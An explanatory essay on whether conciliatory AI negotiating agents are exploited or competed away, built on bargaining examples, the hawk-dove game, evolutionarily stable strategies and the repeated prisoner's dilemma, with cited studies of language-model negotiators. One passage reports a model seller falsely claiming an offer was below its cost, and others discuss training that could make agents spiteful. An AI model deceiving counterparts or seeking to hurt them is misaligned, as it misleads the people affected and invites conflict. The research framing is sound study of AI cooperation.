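# Conciliatory AI: whether agents that concede and forgive are exploited, and whether competition removes them

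## What it means for a conciliatory AI to be exploited or selected against

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person, firm or state, called its principal. It makes offers, places orders and answers another party's demands. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When two agents with different principals meet, the principals' interests usually overlap only in part, because both want a deal but each wants the larger share of it.

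A conciliatory agent has a stable tendency to concede, forgive or avoid conflict, even when a tougher response is available. Some researchers who study conflict between AI systems want to build such agents. A common objection is that tougher counterparts will take advantage of them. Another is that people will copy, buy or train losing agents less often, until few remain. These claims are separate, and evidence for one may not support the other.

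In an invented example, a buyer's agent is shopping for a used machine worth 100 to its principal. The seller would accept anything above 60, but the buyer does not know this. The buyer's agent opens at 50 and then always proposes the midpoint between its own offer and the seller's asking price. A seller's agent that asks 110 gets 80, and each side gains 20. After a few hundred sales, the seller's agent has learned to ask 140. The midpoint is now 95, so the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5.

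Opening numbers affect real systems similarly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over a car on ten terms, from price to warranty. The final agreements followed the first price offered far more closely than they followed what either side valued. Sellers were more accommodating than buyers. When only the seller received a ranked summary of the other side's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither received one. The models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain differently. The researchers also didn't test a stubborn seller in the same position, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

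### Conceding, forgiving and avoiding conflict

An agent can concede, avoid conflict or forgive without doing all three. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict among AI systems, describes a bargainer by what it demands and what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the contested resource alone or starting a fight. Conceding means lowering the demand, while avoiding conflict means choosing a peaceful fallback. An agent that insists on 70% of a resource but walks away peacefully when the other side insists on 50% avoids conflict without conceding. Forgiving means going back to cooperating after the other side has cheated, so it requires a history between the two. A buyer can forgive a late delivery without conceding on price.

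Researchers can at least measure concession. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) tracked how far language-model agents backed down from an initial refund demand. Agents high in agreeableness, the psychologists' term for a warm and accommodating temperament, had given up more than 40% by the last turns, while agents low in agreeableness stayed under 10% for most of the conversation.

How easily an agent is exploited also depends on whether its conciliation is conditional. Unconditional conciliation means conceding no matter what the other side does, as the buyer's agent in the invented sale does. Conditional conciliation means conceding or forgiving only while the other side reciprocates. How well this protects the agent depends on the condition. If the buyer's agent raised its offer by 10 whenever the seller came down by 10, starting from 50 and 140, the two would still meet at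 95. The seller would have reciprocated throughout, but from an opening price it never expected to get. Splitting the difference only with sellers who open below 120 would have removed the reward for asking 140, but it would also have lost some sales.

### Exploitation needs a baseline

Here, an agent is exploited if a counterpart takes more from it because it is conciliatory, and it ends up worse off than a tougher agent would have in its place. The first condition holds in the invented sale, since the seller asks 140 only because splitting the difference rewards a high asking price, but checking the second requires some arithmetic.

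A tougher buyer that never pays more than 80 would average 10 per negotiation (half of 20) if the seller gave way half the time and otherwise walked off. The splitter earns only 5, so in that case the seller is exploiting it. If the seller gave way only one time in five, the tougher buyer would average 4. The splitter would still earn only a seventh of what the seller earns, which is unequal and perhaps unfair, but it would earn even less by holding firm.

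Failed talks can also cost something in themselves. Let p be the chance that the tough agent gets its deal, G its gain when it does, C the cost of a breakdown, and S what the soft agent earns. Toughness pays when

p × G − (1 − p) × C > S.

With G at 20 and S at 5, a tough agent that loses nothing when talks break down has to close more than 25% of its deals to come out ahead. If it loses 3 in wasted time at each breakdown, the figure rises to about 35%. If a breakdown means a fight and a loss of 30, the figure is 70%. The same soft behaviour can therefore count as being exploited in a market with many sellers, where a breakdown does little harm, but be sensible next to a dangerous neighbour, where a breakdown could mean a fight.

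Toughness loses deals, sometimes nearly all of them. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports bargaining runs in which agents built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were given a disagreeable personality. They moved off their opening offer in 90% of runs but accepted a deal in only 1%. Such toughness gives them little advantage over soft agents, though a disagreeable personality is probably a poor stand-in for the toughness of a skilled negotiator. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study with a milder contrast. Language models made modest proposals that their counterparts usually accepted, humans made tougher ones that were rejected more often, and the groups ended with about the same total gains. Those are group totals, however, and a soft agent alone among tough ones could fare much worse.

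The seller also learns. It asks 140 because it has met many splitters. If most buyers refused to go above 80, asking 140 would stop being profitable and p would rise. A tough agent may therefore look bad in its first hundred negotiations and good in its next thousand, so a claim that an agent is exploited should specify a time span.

The word "because" in the definition also matters, since an agent can lose for reasons other than being conciliatory. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, trying to accept offers that would have left it with a loss, although it knew its own value or cost. In another conversation, a Sonnet seller with a cost of 22.4 claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above 25. An agent that takes a losing deal may have made a mistake, and an agent that believes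 a lie is credulous, but neither has to be conciliatory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* distinguishes capabilities, what an agent is able to do, from propensities, what it tends to do. It warns that cooperation which comes from strategic incompetence could give false reassurance about safety. Likewise, the losses of an incompetent agent seem to be weak evidence about a competent one that prefers to settle.

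### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to take advantage. Two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
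| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* treats the game as a problem of commitment (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as able as a person at most tasks). Both players would sign a binding contract to cooperate, but without one they have no reason to keep the promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome in such mixed situations where someone could gain without anyone else losing. By that definition, mutual defection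 is a conflict, as is a war or an emptied fishery.

An agent that always cooperates gets 0 against a defector, which gets 5. The defector finishes 5 points ahead, but the cooperator loses only 1 point by being exploited, because it would have got 1 had it defected too. Against another cooperator it gets 3, where a defector would have got 5. Nobody has exploited it, since its partner also cooperated, but it has forgone 2 points, and whether they matter depends on who is comparing scores.

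The table is more useful for keeping track of payoffs than for predicting behavior. In an equilibrium, each agent's choice is a best reply to the others', and DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, doubts that capable AI bargainers will know enough about each other's strategies to reach one. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out two problems with experiments that run the game on language models. The game is probably in the models' training data, and rewording it without changing the payoffs can change what they do.

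### When selection happens

Selection happens when some types of agent are copied, kept or bought more than others because of how they perform. It requires three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls variation, retention and differential fitness. Variation means that the agents differ, here in how readily they concede. Retention means that later agents resemble the earlier ones they come from, which is easy with software because a firm can duplicate an agent exactly or reuse its instructions. Differential fitness means that the difference between agents affects how often each type is copied. Fitness is whatever determines that rate, and it need not be anything the agent wants.

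Selection stops if any one of its conditions is missing. If every firm in a market uses the same model with the same instructions, selection has no variation to act on, however badly the model bargains. If firms choose their agents by running cost, the splitter's poor prices don't affect whether it is chosen. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that competitive pressure can exist where nothing is able to adapt, in which case it does not lead to selection.

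AI agents are selected in several ways, most directly by training. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. Customers also choose between products, firms keep or replace agents based on their results, and states buy some systems and ban others. Not all of these forms of selection reward toughness. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, expects that failure to reach agreement will usually lower an agent's reward in training, which would favour agents that can settle with the partners they meet there. A customer may also be happy with the splitter, because the machine arrives after short talks and nobody mentions that 80 was possible, so the agent may spread even though it loses money in every sale.

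An agent can also be selected against without being exploited. It may earn a steady 3 from every partner and still disappear because its owner copies whichever type earned 5. There is disagreement about how strongly such pressures determine the character of AI systems. In simulations by Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), reported in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the relative success of the aggressive strategies depended on which model had written them.

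Which agents are selected against depends heavily on whether the selector compares absolute or relative payoffs. An absolute payoff is what an agent earns, and a relative payoff is what it earns compared with someone else. The two can rank the same agents in opposite orders. In another invented example, one agent closes a deal worth 20 to itself and 30 to its counterpart, while a second pushes so hard that its deal shrinks to 10 for itself and 2 for its counterpart. The first agent has the higher absolute payoff, 20 to 10, but the second does better relative to its counterpart, because it finishes 8 ahead while the first finishes 10 behind.

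The prisoner's dilemma also changes when each side's score is its own payoff minus the other's. A lone defector scores plus 5, its victim scores minus 5, and both sides score zero if they make the same choice. Mutual cooperation is then worth exactly as much as mutual defection, so neither side has a reason to cooperate. Clifton concludes that if developers train agents by selecting those that do best relative to their opponents, an agent has reason to give up some of its own payoff to hurt the other side. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues still considered it an open question whether agents trained this way become more prone to conflict.

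A relative measure must also specify whom the agent is compared with. A principal choosing between two buying agents compares what each would have paid for the machine and doesn't care about the seller's profit. Between two rival states, the counterpart is also the competitor, so its losses can count as gains. Soft agents should survive the first kind of comparison much more easily.

### Where the question came from

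The question grew out of work on preventing catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems. Making each system faithful to its owner does not obviously prevent such conflict. Torges draws an analogy to the Cuban missile crisis, in which both governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. Researchers have therefore taken an interest in the systems' dispositions. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward traits such as spite. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data or methods to reduce vengefulness and the tendency to treat every interaction as a contest with one winner. They also cite simulations in which agents averse to inequality cooperated more.

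Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones, and those will win. His main concern is selfishness towards humans, which is broader than hard bargaining, but the argument that conciliatory AIs would be outcompeted has the same form. The worry that they would be exploited rests on Torges's point that an agent might reject an unfair offer, even knowing that war will follow, because a standing commitment to reject such offers makes it harder to exploit. Training away the willingness to refuse would presumably remove that protection.

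People who propose making AI more conciliatory have anticipated that it could be exploited or selected against. Clifton wants to remove the harmful training incentives without affecting agents' competitiveness. The Center on Long-Term Risk is now working on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were, and that can reduce the damage from conflict "without shifting bargaining power". Hammond and colleagues accept that in many settings cooperation depends on a willingness to punish cheaters, but call vengefulness a crude way to do this. Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer can remove spite and vengefulness from an agent while leaving it able to refuse a bad offer.

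## The hawk-dove game

Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The winner of such a contest tends to leave more offspring, which raises the question of why natural selection has not favoured males that fight to the death. Biologists used to say that animals hold back because all-out fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection between whole groups was often strong enough to produce this restraint, and looked for an explanation in which it benefits the individual animal.

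Their explanation rests on the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative that enters the population. Let E(I, J) be the average payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The tie-breaking condition covers a newcomer that does exactly as well against the common strategy as the common strategy does against itself. Such a newcomer can spread by luck and start meeting its own kind, so the common strategy has to do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

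The hawk-dove game is the simplest model of the problem. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories that he invented it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when hawks and doves were a popular theme. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the 1973 paper does not contain it. The version below comes from *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976).

### Why doves survive among hawks

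Two agents compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or get hurt. When two doves meet, they settle without a fight, and each has an even chance of getting the prize. The table shows the row agent's average payoff, with numbers for V = 4 and C = 10.

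| | Other is a hawk | Other is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is a hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Agent is a dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Suppose that a share p of the population are hawks and that agents meet at random. Then

hawks average p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V,

doves average (1 − p)V/2,

and the difference between them is (V − pC)/2. Hawks do better than doves while p is below V/C and worse once p is above it. If C exceeds V, the hawk share therefore settles at V/C. In the example that is 40%, and both types average 1.2. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that this mixture is evolutionarily stable. It can consist of 40% of animals that always fight, or of animals that each fight 40% of the time.

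A hawk takes the whole prize from every dove it meets, because doves retreat. Doves still persist, because hawks also meet hawks. In a population of only hawks, the average payoff is −3. A single dove there would lose every contest but earn 0, which is more than the hawks average, so doves would spread.

Whether hawks exploit doves depends on what the dove's payoff is compared with. A dove that meets a hawk is right to retreat, because it gets 0, while a hawk in its place would average −3. Over all its meetings, however, a dove can still do worse than a hawk would. When hawks are only 10% of the population, they average 3.3 and doves average 1.8. The gap shrinks as hawks become more common and disappears when they reach 40%. At that point both average 1.2, less than the 2 they would average in a population of doves.

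The result changes when the value of the prize (V) is greater than the loss from injury (C). The teaching notes *Hawks & Doves* take V = 10 and C = 5. A hawk that meets another hawk then averages 2.5, which is better than the 0 it would get by retreating. Hawks earn more than doves whatever their share of the population, so they replace the doves entirely. The average payoff falls from 5 in a population of doves to 2.5 in a population of hawks, but no single agent would gain by switching back to dove.

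### When like meets like

These results assume that agents meet at random. *When Doves Conspire* (1980) added nonrandom encounters to the early models. In *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982) argued that random meeting seems rare in nature, since family ties, social structure and habit all affect who meets whom. Assortment is the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) describes a simple model of it introduced by the biologist Alan Grafen. With probability r, an agent meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population.

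Take r = 0.2 and the same payoffs as before, V = 4 and C = 10. Hawks now average 2.6 − 5.6p and doves average 2 − 1.6p. The two are equal at p = 0.15. Hawks therefore fall from 40% to 15% of the population, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.76. In general, the stable hawk share falls from V/C to

V/C − r/(1 − r),

or to zero if this is negative. A rare hawk among doves averages 4 − 7r, while the doves average 2. Once r is above 2/7, about 0.29, the hawk earns less than the doves around it and cannot spread.

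*Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (Bergstrom, 2000) applies the same formula to contests between relatives, where r is the degree of relationship (1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half siblings). With these payoffs, hawks could not spread if every contest were between full siblings, but the formula gives about 7% hawks if every contest were between half siblings.

Enough assortment can let doves spread even where V exceeds C. With V = 10 and C = 5, a rare dove among hawks averages 5r and the hawks average 2.5, so the dove spreads once r is above 1/2. It does so without becoming tougher, because assortment makes doves meet other doves more often and hawks fight each other more often.

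Assortment protects doves only if they meet other doves more often than hawks meet doves. A conciliatory model doesn't get this protection just by being common. If its copies make up 90% of the agents in a market and matching is random, both the copies and a new hawk will meet a copy about nine times out of ten.

### Agents that fight only under some conditions

Hawks and doves behave the same way in every contest. Conditional strategies can do better than either, and some of them yield quite often.

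In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price favoured the retaliator, a strategy that starts peacefully and fights only if attacked. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A win added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing such an injury. In a population of retaliators, a retaliator averaged 29.0 points, a hawk −18.1, and a bully, which attacks but gives way to an opponent that keeps hitting back, 11.9.

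This result had a weakness, because the simulation's closest equivalent to a dove, called a mouse, also averaged 29.0 among retaliators, since neither starts a fight. Selection therefore does not remove mice from the population, and their presence rewards aggression. Once mice made up more than 7%, plain retaliation gave way to a strategy that retaliated but also attacked occasionally, and kept attacking if the other did not hit back. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators weaken reciprocators in a similar way.

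Retaliators and mice also earn the same against mice, so retaliator is not quite evolutionarily stable by the strict definition. Maynard Smith and Parker report a further correction by Gale and Eaves, who found a second stable outcome for the same set of strategies, a mixture of hawks and bullies. A population's initial mix of strategies determines which outcome it reaches. A conciliatory strategy may therefore be secure once established but unable to become established among aggressive ones.

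The bourgeois strategy is to fight as the owner of a resource and yield as the intruder. Suppose each agent is the owner in half its contests. Against a population of bourgeois agents, the average payoffs are:

| Strategy | Payoff against bourgeois | With V = 4, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V/2 | 2 |
| Dove | V/4 | 1 |
| Hawk | (3V − C)/4 | 0.5 |

Two bourgeois agents never fight, and each wins as the owner, so each averages V/2. Against bourgeois agents, a hawk gets 4 as the owner but averages −3 as the intruder, for an overall average of (3V − C)/4. A dove shares the prize as the owner and gets nothing as the intruder, for an average of V/4. V/2 is always more than V/4, and it exceeds (3V − C)/4 whenever C exceeds V. Bourgeois is therefore stable under the same condition that lets doves survive, and because bourgeois agents never fight each other, their average payoff is as high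 as in a population of doves.

For the rule to work, both sides only need to see who the owner is. Ownership need not make an agent stronger or the prize more valuable to it. The opposite rule, in which the intruder fights and the owner yields, is stable for the same reason.

An assessor fights when it is the stronger of the two and yields when it is the weaker. If the stronger party always won, a hawk among assessors would gain 4 in half its contests and lose 10 in the other half, for an average of −3. Assessors would average 2. Maynard Smith and Parker also let the stronger side win only with probability x. It is then stable for the weaker side to yield whenever

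C/V > (1 − x)/x.

If the stronger side wins 70% of fights, the weaker side should yield as long as C is more than about 0.43 times V. Yielding to a stronger opponent can therefore survive at prizes that would eliminate plain doves, provided both sides can tell who is stronger. If each believes it is the stronger, they fight. In one model, animals that looked bigger than they were, but backed down according to their true size, could always spread until others learned to detect the bluff.

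### Evidence from animals and people

Equal payoffs for different strategies are the clearest sign of a stable mixture. Maynard Smith and Parker found them in male dung flies, which wait for females at cow pats. More females come to a fresh pat than to a stale one, but a male that stays on has fewer rivals. Males that left early had about the same mating success as males that left late. The flies were competing by waiting, though, so this supports the idea of a stable mixture more than the hawk-dove payoffs.

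*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played the game over 120-second periods and were paid continuously. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the predicted mixture. When the experimenters divided the same players into two populations, play moved towards an outcome in which one population fights and the other gives way. This suggests that if agents belong to visibly different groups, such as buyers and sellers, one group may end up doing most of the yielding even though its members started out no more conciliatory than the other's.

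Ownership seems to settle some animal contests. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Kummer on hamadryas baboons, in which one male spent 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male then avoided a conflict over her. When the roles were reversed with another female, the male that had yielded before kept her. In an experiment by Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, two males occupied the same hilltop on alternate days. After two weeks, Gilbert released both on the same day, and they had a long and physically damaging contest, as one would expect if each treated itself as the owner. Each experiment involved only one pair of males.

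The best-known case is the speckled wood butterfly, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In 1978, Davies reported catching the owner of a patch and releasing it after another male had taken its place. The new owner won every time after a brief contest, as expected if the males follow the bourgeois strategy.

Leimar and McNamara report that later work did not confirm this. When an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the original owner typically won the territory back. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently encountered females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win. An owner may therefore fight harder because it has learned that the territory is valuable. Territories do seem to be valuable, since residents got about twice as many matings as non-residents in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males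 in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007).

It is also unclear how well the butterflies fit the model. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* describes their contests as aerial chases without apparent physical attacks, so C may be little more than lost time and energy. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* found that winners and losers already behaved differently before they met, and that small artificial marks could affect who won. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* suggests that the marks changed how attractive a male looked to its opponent, and so how long the opponent chased it. If so, some of the "contests" are partly mistaken courtship. Leimar and McNamara conclude that when owners win, in butterflies and elsewhere, they probably do so because they fight better or have more to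 gain.

The evidence for assessment looks stronger. When a strange ram joins a group of Dall sheep, its rank depends partly on the size of its horns, and rams clash only with others of about their own size. Leimar and McNamara add that in many species weapons have evolved from small and dangerous to large and showy, which makes sense if rivals mainly use them to compare strength.

### What changes when the agents are software

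The model's account of inheritance fits software well, though other assumptions fit less well. Maynard Smith and Parker note that their stability conditions are exact when strategies reproduce asexually. Copied programs meet this condition, unlike animals that reproduce sexually.

The model most clearly fails to fit AI agents in its assumption of fixed types. A hawk in the model always remains a hawk, whereas a firm can edit its agent overnight. That alone need not upset the mixture of 40% hawks, because at that point nobody gains by switching. But evolutionary stability only protects a strategy against rare newcomers, and one software update can change most of a population at once. Suppose everyone follows the bourgeois rule and a supplier switches some agents to the opposite rule. Agents with different rules sometimes both fight and sometimes both hold back, and in the example they average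 −0.5 against each other. The rule that most agents follow has the higher average payoff, so the new rule does better once the supplier has switched more than half of them.

Software can also adapt to each opponent. An agent that recognised types in advance could attack doves and retreat from hawks. In the 40% mixture it would average 2.4, twice what the others earn. It would leave the whole prize to hawks and nothing to doves, so recognition makes visible toughness more valuable. Maynard Smith and Price saw a similar effect in male elephants in musth, a periodic state of aggression with a visible secretion that is hard to fake. Other elephants avoid them. An owner that can choose how tough its agent is may want other agents to avoid it in the same way. Animals can also learn by watching fights, and Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, showed that some of this eavesdropping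 is advantageous when losing a fight is harmful enough.

Random meetings are also a poor assumption for software. Krivan, Galanthay and Cressman (2018) combined pair formation with population growth and found that hawks and doves could still coexist, so coexistence does not depend on the simplest version of the model, but it does depend on hawks meeting each other. If tough agents can search for soft partners and avoid tough ones, they escape the fights that keep their numbers down. Soft agents can also protect themselves without becoming tougher if they can choose their partners.

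Two copies of the same program may be equally strong even when their principals are not. A small firm's agent and a large firm's agent may bargain equally well, for example, but a breakdown in negotiations could hurt the small firm much more. The assessor model then fits better, and the small firm's agent may do best by yielding, regardless of its temperament.

The basic game assumes that a dove that retreats gets 0 and goes on to its next contest. Whether that holds depends on what the agents are competing for. Suppose the payoff for retreating is instead −K, perhaps because losing the contract or territory weakens the dove's principal. With V = 4 and C = 10, the stable hawk share becomes 2/(5 − K), which is 40% when K is 0, 67% when K is 2, and 100% when K reaches 3. In their simulation, Maynard Smith and Price found that hawks would win if an uninjured retreat were as damaging as a serious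 injury.

Some animals fight dangerously when losing would leave them little chance to reproduce. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, since at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in a fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's prospects after the contest explain restraint better than the threat of retaliation does. If this also holds for conciliatory AI agents, it would be important that a principal who loses one negotiation can return for the next.

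The harm from a fight must also fall on the party that decides whether to fight. A program can't get hurt, and its owner can restore it from a copy, so C is whatever harm the conflict does to the principal. If the harm falls on someone else, C is low for the purposes of selection and hawks spread, however destructive their fights are. Very dangerous weapons can also favor hawks. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that hawk would become stable if the chance of injury from each dangerous move rose from 10% to 90%, because striking first would usually settle the contest before the other side could strike back.

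Ordinary bargaining favors doves more than the hawk-dove game does in one respect. When two hawks fight, one of them gets the prize, but two stubborn negotiators who deadlock both get nothing. An agent facing a stubborn counterpart therefore does better by accepting a poor deal than by holding out, as long as the poor deal beats no deal. Under that condition, hawks cannot take over completely in a model with otherwise similar assumptions, even if a breakdown does no harm beyond the lost deal.

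All of this assumes that selection rewards what an agent earns over many meetings. If it rewards outscoring the opponent instead, hawks have the advantage, because a hawk scores 4 points more than a dove when they meet, and two hawks score the same on average. Injuries no longer count against hawks, because two fighting hawks are injured equally often. A dove can do well in a large population while losing to every hawk it meets, but if its only rival is a hawk and the higher scorer survives, the dove will lose.

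## Forgiveness and extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can repay the other's cooperation or punish its defection in later rounds, which is impossible if they meet only once. The payoffs in each round are as before: 3 each if both cooperate; 1 each if both defect; and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

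Repetition does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. In that round neither has later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, avoids a known ending by having the experimenter throw a die after each round and stop the game at a six. The continuation probability, the chance that there will be another round, is then 5/6, and the game lasts six rounds on average.

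### Axelrod's tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

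Tit for Tat, the simplest strategy, won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It never outscores an opponent because it defects only in reply to a defection, so it ends every game either level or 5 points behind.

The eight highest-ranked programs were the only ones that never defected first, at least until the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. A program that defected first could get a few points ahead of its opponent, but it often lost many more through the retaliation that followed. The top eight earned about 600 points when they played each other.

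Forgiveness also helped. The lowest-ranked of the eight answered a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Axelrod found that Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won if anyone had entered it. He concluded that even the experts had been too competitive for their own good.

Tit for Tat won again in a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries, but such results depend on which other strategies enter. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that does well across them.

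### How likely another round has to be

Let w be the probability that the game continues for another round. Tit for Tat's next move depends only on its partner's last one, so the partner faces just two situations, one where Tit for Tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. If the partner always responds the same way to each situation, only three patterns of play are possible.

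| Play against Tit for Tat | Payoffs by round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 3/(1 − w) |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | 5 + w/(1 − w) |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 5/(1 − w²) |

Cooperating does better than constant defection if

3 > 5(1 − w) + w, which means w > 1/2,

and better than alternating if

3(1 + w) > 5, which means w > 2/3.

Tit for Tat therefore needs a continuation probability of at least 2/3, which means games that average at least three rounds. At 0.6, constant defection still scores less than constant cooperation, but a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages about 7.8 points, compared with 7.5 for one that always cooperates.

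Axelrod's best-known real-world example is the trench warfare of the First World War. Small units faced each other for long periods, and soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, against their commanders' orders. The calculation also assumes that each player recognises the other. A counterpart that can return under a new name can make every round its first, and defecting against Tit for Tat in the first round earns 5.

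### Mistakes and forgiveness

Suppose two Tit for Tat players have been cooperating and one of them defects by accident. In the next round the other retaliates while the first cooperates. Then the first retaliates while the other cooperates, and so on. They take turns getting 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 each instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also leave both defecting and earning 1. Over a very long game, however rare the mistakes are, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves. Each player then averages 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves at random.

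In the first tournament, a program called JOSS played like Tit for Tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other side had cooperated. In its game with Tit for Tat, two of these defections were enough to make both programs defect in every round after round 25. They finished with 241 and 236 points, when each would have scored 600 if both had always cooperated.

Generous Tit for Tat escapes cycles of retaliation by sometimes ignoring a defection. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it cooperates with probability g after the other player defects. If g is 1/3, a single mistake between two players using this strategy leads to two retaliations on average before they return to cooperation.

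More forgiveness would end the feud sooner, but it would also reward deliberate defection. In a very long game against generous Tit for Tat, a player that always cooperates averages 3. One that always defects gets 5 when it is forgiven and 1 when it is not, for an average of

5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g,

which is more than 3 once g is above 1/2. One that alternates gets 5 each time it defects, because it has just cooperated. In the next round it cooperates and gets 3 if the other forgives it and 0 otherwise. Its average is

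(5 + 3g)/2,

which is more than 3 once g is above 1/3. Alternating sets the lower limit, so 1/3 is the most forgiveness that is safe.

If g is 0.4, for example, an alternating partner averages 3.1 and the generous player 2.1. The partner earns more by exploiting this forgiveness than it would by always cooperating, whereas a less forgiving player would have given it reason to cooperate. In a shorter game the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3w), where w is the continuation probability. It is about 26% when w is 0.9 and zero when w is 2/3. The limit also depends on the payoffs. If cooperating means paying c to give the other player b, the limit in a long game is 1 − c/b. A player who pays 5 to give 15, as in one of Sigmund's examples, can safely forgive up to two-thirds of defections.

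In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population that began with equal shares of 100 strategies, which differed in how often they cooperated after the other player cooperated or defected. At first the strategy closest to constant defection spread and most others nearly disappeared. Then a strategy close to Tit for Tat replaced it. Generous Tit for Tat, with a forgiveness rate of about 1/3, took over only much later. As Discover magazine explained, the nice strategies needed help from less nice ones, which then vanished. Generous Tit for Tat could sustain a population of cooperators, but only after a less forgiving strategy had removed the defectors.

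### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

A population of reciprocators has a weakness that develops in steps and does not depend on any single encounter. It resembles the trouble that mice caused among retaliators.

If everyone plays Tit for Tat and nobody makes mistakes, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 from everyone, as the others do, so selection neither favours nor opposes it. Its share can still change by luck, which is called neutral drift. In a population of N agents, a single unconditional cooperator has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing everyone else. Most such newcomers die out, but new ones keep arriving. If mistakes happen, unconditional cooperators have a small advantage among Tit for Tat players because they don't prolong feuds.

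Let x be the share of unconditional cooperators when a defector arrives. In a long game, the defector gets 5 a round from each of them and about 1 from each Tit for Tat player, for an average of about 1 + 4x. Everyone else still earns about 3, so the defector does better than the others once x is above one half. The threshold is lower in shorter games, because the defector's first defection against Tit for Tat contributes a larger part of its total. It is 44% when the continuation probability is 0.9, and 25% when it is 2/3.

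As defectors spread, unconditional cooperators suffer most because they get 0 in every round against a defector, while Tit for Tat players are exploited only in the first round. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, defectors can exploit nobody after the first round, and Tit for Tat players can recover because they earn 3 per round from each other. To recover when the continuation probability is 0.9, they need to make up only about 6% of a population that otherwise consists of defectors.

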